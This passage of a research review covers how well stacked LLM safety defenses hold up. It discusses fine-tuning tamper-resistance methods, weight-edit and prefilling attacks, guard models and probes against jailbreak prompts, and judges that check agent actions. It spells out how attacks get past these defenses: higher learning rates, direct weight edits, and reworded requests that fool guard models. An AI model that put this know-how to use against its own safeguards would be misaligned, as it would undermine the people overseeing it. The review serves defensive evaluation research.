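Two such defenses are hard to find. Rosati and colleagues consider the distance hard to increase because a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most tasks. They focus on curvature instead, and prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of these defenses by making the model larger, with effort that grows linearly with the model's size. Stacking defenses from that class could multiply the delay, but this one countermeasure could then remove all of it.

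The learning rate also matters, as it did for hosted defenses. Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning restored dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the lowest rate they used, a model with TAR answered 30.7% of the questions correctly after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it reached 63.8% in about 66 steps. The corresponding results for RepNoise were 46.8% after 510 steps and 62.7% after 30. Because the attacker chooses the rate, delays measured at one setting can't be reliably added or multiplied.

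Delays are more useful against accidents, because a user who isn't trying to break the defenses has no reason to keep training until they fail. If the travel agency trained an open model on its 1,000 records in batches of eight, three passes would take 375 steps, and only one example in twenty would be harmful. A stack of defenses that could withstand 300 steps of purely harmful training would probably withstand that too.

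### TAR and SEAM combined with ART

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested stacks of open-weight defenses. They considered three kinds of attack: harmful fine-tuning, editing the weights directly without training, and prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. They developed ART, which prepares a model for direct weight edits, and added it to TAR and SEAM.

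The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts on which fine-tuning and weight edits succeeded, with the multiplicative prediction for the pair:

| Model and attack | First defense | Neither | First defense alone | ART alone | Both | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | TAR | 76.6 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weight edits | TAR | 99 | 83 | 65 | 67 | 54.5 |
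| Gemma-3-1B, weight edits | TAR | 93 | 76 | 49 | 55 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, weight edits | SEAM | 93 | 80 | 49 | 64 | 42.2 |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that stacking defenses combines their strengths, which is mostly right on Llama. TAR protects against fine-tuning, ART protects against weight edits, and the pair offers some protection against both. ART also seems to improve TAR's resistance to fine-tuning, although ART alone has no effect against fine-tuning.

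Against weight edits, however, every pair did worse than ART alone, by only two points on Llama but by 15 with SEAM on Gemma. The pairs did slightly better against prefilling, which succeeded on at most 2% of prompts on Gemma, compared with 5% for ART alone. On Llama, the combined defenses covered more types of attack but provided no backup if one defense failed, and 43% of fine-tuning attacks still succeeded.

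These results also show that weight edits, like a large training budget, can be a common cause of failure. They need no training, so an attacker can use them to bypass defenses that only make training slow or destructive.

### TamperBench

A developer choosing two defenses might start with the two that score best alone. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest comparison, covering 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering: six harmful fine-tuning attacks, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one method that changes the model's internal activity while it runs. For almost every combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

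All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with a worst StrongREJECT score above 0.74 after tampering. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so greater size didn't seem to help.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, and only two of these showed any improvement:

- TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, its score on the general knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.
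- CRL, which trains the model to process harmful requests differently, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks it made no difference, with an average of 0.85 either way.

Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses to three models. CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which strengthens the neurons behind refusal, made as little difference as Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model but had no effect on the other two.

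The researchers also tuned a simplified version of TAR against the short, weak attack they had used on Booster. Under that attack, the tuned defense lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full fine-tuning attack, however, models with either tuned defense still scored at least 0.82. This is consistent with a shared limit on training, although the two attacks differed in more than length.

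TamperBench doesn't report how well the rankings of defenses agree across attacks. The results for CRL suggest they don't agree fully, since CRL helped against accidents but not malicious training. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues described CRL, under the name Triplet, as a leading defense. In the later version, they conclude that current defenses largely fail.

Rankings also depend on the scoring method. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at regular points during an attack and combine the results over the run. On that measure, TAR came last of eleven models, while latent adversarial training did best of the three defenses tested. TAR's average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. Safety means the error rate on dangerous biology questions, so the model got about 8% of them right, well below chance. It had probably lost the ability to give a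 valid answer.

TAR can therefore look like the best defense or the worst, depending on whether the test counts capability. The top two defenses in one ranking may not be the best pair to combine, or even the two best individually.

### Few dimensions of resistance

Che and colleagues found that defenses did not resist different attacks in many unrelated ways, which limits a developer's chances of finding two that cover each other's weaknesses. They tested 65 models with eleven attacks, five that used prompts and six that tampered with the model, and recorded how much each attack raised the model's score on dangerous biology questions.

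They then used principal component analysis, which captures most of the differences in a large table with a few combined scales. Three scales explained 89% of the variation in attack success. If the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three scales would have explained only about 27%. In a second test, three scales explained 96% of the variation across nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

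A model that resists one attack therefore tends to resist similar ones. This makes it harder to find defenses with different weak points, and adding tests of the same type does little to show whether a second defense is useful. The main division was between harmful fine-tuning and everything else. The harmful fine-tuning attacks also differed considerably from one another, so defenses against them may still differ in useful ways.

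The figures probably overstate how simple resistance is. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them were eight versions of each of eight methods, so many were closely related. The second test had only nine models, so a few scales could fairly easily explain most of the variation.

The analysis also compares attacks, not defenses. It shows that a model's resistance to one attack often predicts its resistance to another, but two defenses could still be strong against different attacks. To find such a pair, researchers need to record which defenses fail against each attack.

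## Measured failure correlation in a stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which attacks got past each of seven safeguards around a chat model and measured how strongly the safeguards' failures were correlated. They studied harmful prompts rather than harmful fine-tuning, so the attacker never trains the model.

The results still matter for fine-tuning because a host can put the same safeguards around a customer's fine-tuned model as the last layer of defense. The method also applies to fine-tuning defenses, and it could measure how their failures correlate, which harmful scores can't.

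### Three questions about joint failure

Suppose an attacker wants a chat model to write a phishing email, and two filters, A and B, protect the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions:

- *Can the attacker get the same behavior past each filter?* One prompt gets the email past A, and a different prompt gets it past B. Both filters have failed on this behavior.
- *Do both filters fail on the same input?* The attacker sends B the prompt that beat A. If B blocks it, only A has failed on that input.
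- *What gets through the assembled stack?* The attacker faces A and B together and searches for a prompt that beats both.

In this example, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. These answers don't settle the third. The attacker may find a new prompt that both filters miss, or there may be no such prompt because B recognizes any wording that gets past A. Some safeguards also change the prompt, so the next one receives input it wasn't tested on. The formula for joint failure applies only to the second question.

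### The experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small chat models from 2023 on 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Vicuna-7B is fairly easy to attack, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses much more often. For each behavior and each safeguard, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get past that safeguard and produce a harmful answer. The researchers ran every search three times with different random seeds, and a grading model judged each answer five times.

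They then repeated the experiment with a second kind of attack, in which another language model rewrites the request. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Vicuna when one safeguard worked alone:

| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
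| Early probe | Looks for signs of harm in an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Does the same in a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

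Against the first attack, the guard model did most of the work. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference.

The first attack got past the guard model 3% of the time, and the second got past it 19% of the time. The second attack was far weaker against the unprotected model and tried a median of 24 prompts per behavior, compared with 720 for the first, so a larger search can't explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flagged the first attack's prompts as attempts to trick the model but classified the second attack's rewritten requests as harmless. The guard still stopped the second attack about four fifths of the time, but a provider who had tested only the first would have underestimated the second's success rate by a factor of about six.

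The guard model and the two text filters blocked the same share of prompts on Vicuna and Llama-2 because their output doesn't depend on the chat model. The probes use the chat model's internal activity, and their block rates differed between the two models. A host that serves many fine-tuned models would probably need to retest a probe each time a customer fine-tunes a model.

### Two attack runs with no safeguard

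A positive correlation between two safeguards' failures is hard to interpret on its own. Some behaviors are easier to obtain than others, so even two attack runs on an unprotected model will tend to succeed on the same ones. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared their three control runs against unprotected Vicuna in pairs and got correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

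No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the control's. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The two probes had the highest, but it was only 0.026 above the control, whose own three values differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, mainly because the guard failed too rarely for its failures to correlate strongly with those of the other safeguards.

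With a ρ of about 0.6, these safeguards are far from independent. But the same agreement appears in the control, which has no safeguards, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to a weakness that two safeguards share.

This result is weak evidence about safeguards that work. Testing a safeguard that lets nearly everything through is almost the same as testing the unprotected model again, so two such tests should agree about as well as two control runs. Most of the 15 pairs consist of safeguards like that. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards are weak, and they leave measuring strong ones as an open problem.

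They also estimated how much of the association comes from the difficulty of the behaviors, which they measured by the unprotected model's failures. With difficulty held constant, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained about 71% of the correlation. A second statistical method gave an estimate of 83%.

On Llama-2, difficulty explained only 34%, and the control was too unstable to use. The first attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviors, so a few changed outcomes could shift the correlation substantially. The first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result. Two runs are evidently too few to set a control, because adding a third lowered the average to 0.304 and left eight pairs above it.

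### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, which came from the searches on Vicuna. The failures of the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both returned the model's own answers. The correlation is therefore not evidence of a shared blind spot that would make one worthless as a backup for the other. The researchers could see this because they had also run the unprotected model on the same prompts, which they recommend doing in every such test.

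A safeguard can also block many prompts but add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, since most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### Estimates from separate tests

A provider that has tested each safeguard alone might estimate the whole stack's performance from those results. The natural estimate counts a harmful behavior as obtainable only if every safeguard failed on it separately, and a harmless prompt as refused if any safeguard led to a refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these estimates with direct tests of the assembled stack:

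| What they measured | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard | 47% | 57% |
| Successful attacks on Llama-2, six safeguards without the guard | 1% | 6% |
| Harmless prompts refused on Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

Both kinds of estimate were too favorable. On Vicuna, the best of the six safeguards let through 65% of attacks when used alone. Based on the separate tests, the stack should have lowered that rate by 17 percentage points, but it lowered it by only seven. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards directly, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

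All seven safeguards together, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. The difference is two attempts in 300, too few to show whether the other six safeguards added anything.

The extra refusals came from interactions between safeguards. The stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused by itself. The refusal prompt and the altered copies both change the model's input, so the probes read internal activity that other safeguards have already affected.

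Whether the attack estimate is too high or too low may depend on how the search for attacks is run. In an earlier version of the paper, six safeguards together stopped every attack, although the estimate from the separate tests was that 19% would succeed. The current version starts each search from prompts that already work on the unprotected model, which may explain the reversal. If so, the earlier stack looked strong because the search didn't find good enough attacks.

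### Text-matching rules and AI judges

A later study, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), includes safeguards that were much more effective on their own. It tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%. Both missed the same 29 actions, compared with about six if their failures were independent, which gives a ρ of 0.43. The rules missed 75 actions, more than either judge, but only seven got past both the rules and one of these judges. If their failures were independent, about eight would have, so ρ is close to zero.

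Judges from different companies failed together about as much as judges from the same company. This suggests that adding a different kind of check helps a host more than adding a second moderation model.

Improving a check's own score didn't necessarily make it add more protection in combination, either. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the longer list caught no more dangerous actions than the original rules did.

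Yang found rules and judges nearly independent on fixed cases, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, their failures fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang found that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' joint failures, depending on the measure used, so the 71% for the chat safeguards doesn't hold generally.

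### The training run as the unit

The prompt study recorded one success or failure for each combination of harmful behavior, safeguard and run. In an experiment on fine-tuning defenses, the equivalent of one harmful behavior is a whole training run, including its data and settings. Testing the finished model on 1,000 prompts still counts as one trial of the defense, because every answer comes from the same training run.

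Fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can produce different results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each of their models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. These models had no added defense, so the no-defense arm needs repeated runs as much as the other arms do.

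The researcher first decides what counts as failure, such as a harmful score above 20 in a model that still works well enough to be useful. Each attack, meaning one data file with one set of training settings, then goes through four arms:

1. No defense, which shows how difficult the attack is to resist.
2. Defense A alone.
3. Defense B alone. Together with the second arm, this gives ρ.
4. Both defenses, which shows what the pair really lets through.

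With 100 attacks and three runs per arm, the design would require 1,200 training runs. Fine-tuning a small model took 15 to 30 minutes in the Antibody experiments, so training would take about 300 to 600 hours of computing, plus time for testing.

The attacks have to range from weak to strong. If a defense fails against all of them or none, the correlation between its failures and those of another defense is undefined. If it fails only a few times, the estimate will be as unstable as the one from the Llama-2 control. The researcher could vary the share and source of the harmful examples, the learning rate and the length of training. A quick trial on the undefended model would show whether the attacks vary enough in strength.

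For an alignment-stage defense, some repeats should start by redoing the hardening, since that is also a training run with random variation. Otherwise the result may reflect a single hardened model that happened to be unusually resistant or unusually weak.

Researchers should also check that the seeds differ. In an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, safeguards shared a stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that did nothing would replay the same search, and their failures would appear almost perfectly correlated. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports a similar fault in its fine-tuning tests of TAR. A software library had replaced the chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks reused data orders from the defense's training.

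### Setting the no-defense control

The simplest control trains the undefended model twice on the same file and changes only the seed, but the resulting correlation may be too high a baseline. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and compared how often each one failed to refuse each harmful prompt. The correlation in failure rates was 0.984 between two copies of one base model given the same safety training with different seeds, and 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

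These figures compare prompts, not training attacks, so they can't serve as a control for fine-tuning defenses. But they suggest that changing only the seed can leave the pattern of failures almost unchanged, even if the overall harmful score changes as it did for Fraser and colleagues. If the control were 0.98, hardly any pair of defenses could exceed it.

The second control run would match the prompt study better if the attacker started over. It would keep the same kind of attack but use new examples from the same source, a new seed, and new settings from the same narrow range. The prompt template could also vary, since Zloczower and colleagues list it among the details that overturned earlier results.

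The researcher must then also test defenses A and B on separately drawn versions of each attack. If A and B shared a file while the two control runs did not, they would look more correlated for that reason alone. To test instead whether A and B fail on the same input, the researcher would give them identical files and settings, and use the control that changes only the seed as a ceiling for their correlation.

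### From counts to a correlation

Suppose a researcher tests two defenses on 100 attacks, half of them weak and half strong. These invented counts come from one run per attack:

| Attacks | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 50 |
| Strong | 24 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| All | 25 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

Defense A fails on 35 attacks and B on 50, so f₁ is 0.35 and f₂ is 0.50. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.35 × 0.50, or 17.5% of attacks, but both fail on 25%. The correlation is:

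ρ = (0.25 − 0.175) ÷ √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.075 ÷ 0.238 = 0.31

Because the two defenses fail at different rates, ρ could not have exceeded 0.73 here.

Attack difficulty accounts for all of the correlation. Among the strong attacks, A fails on 60% and B on 80%, and both fail on 48%, which is the product of the two rates. The same holds for the weak attacks, where the rates are 10%, 20% and 2%. The provider still gets less protection than it would if failures were independent across all attacks, because B stops only 10 of the 35 attacks that A misses instead of half of them.

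For the control, suppose two undefended runs each fail on 60 attacks and both fail on 50. The correlation between their failures is (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ 0.24, or 0.58, well above the 0.31 for the two defenses. The experiment would then provide no evidence that A and B share a weakness beyond the difficulty of the attacks.

A hundred attacks give only a rough estimate of failure correlation. In the prompt study, which had 100 behaviors, the 95% interval around a typical correlation was 0.34 wide. Halving that width would take about 400 attacks.

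The fourth arm might show that the pair fails on 31 attacks instead of the 25 in the table, because one defense interferes with the other. That count would still cover only fixed attacks. To test the pair against adaptive attacks, the researcher could use the search over training settings that Hossain and colleagues ran against one defense at a time.
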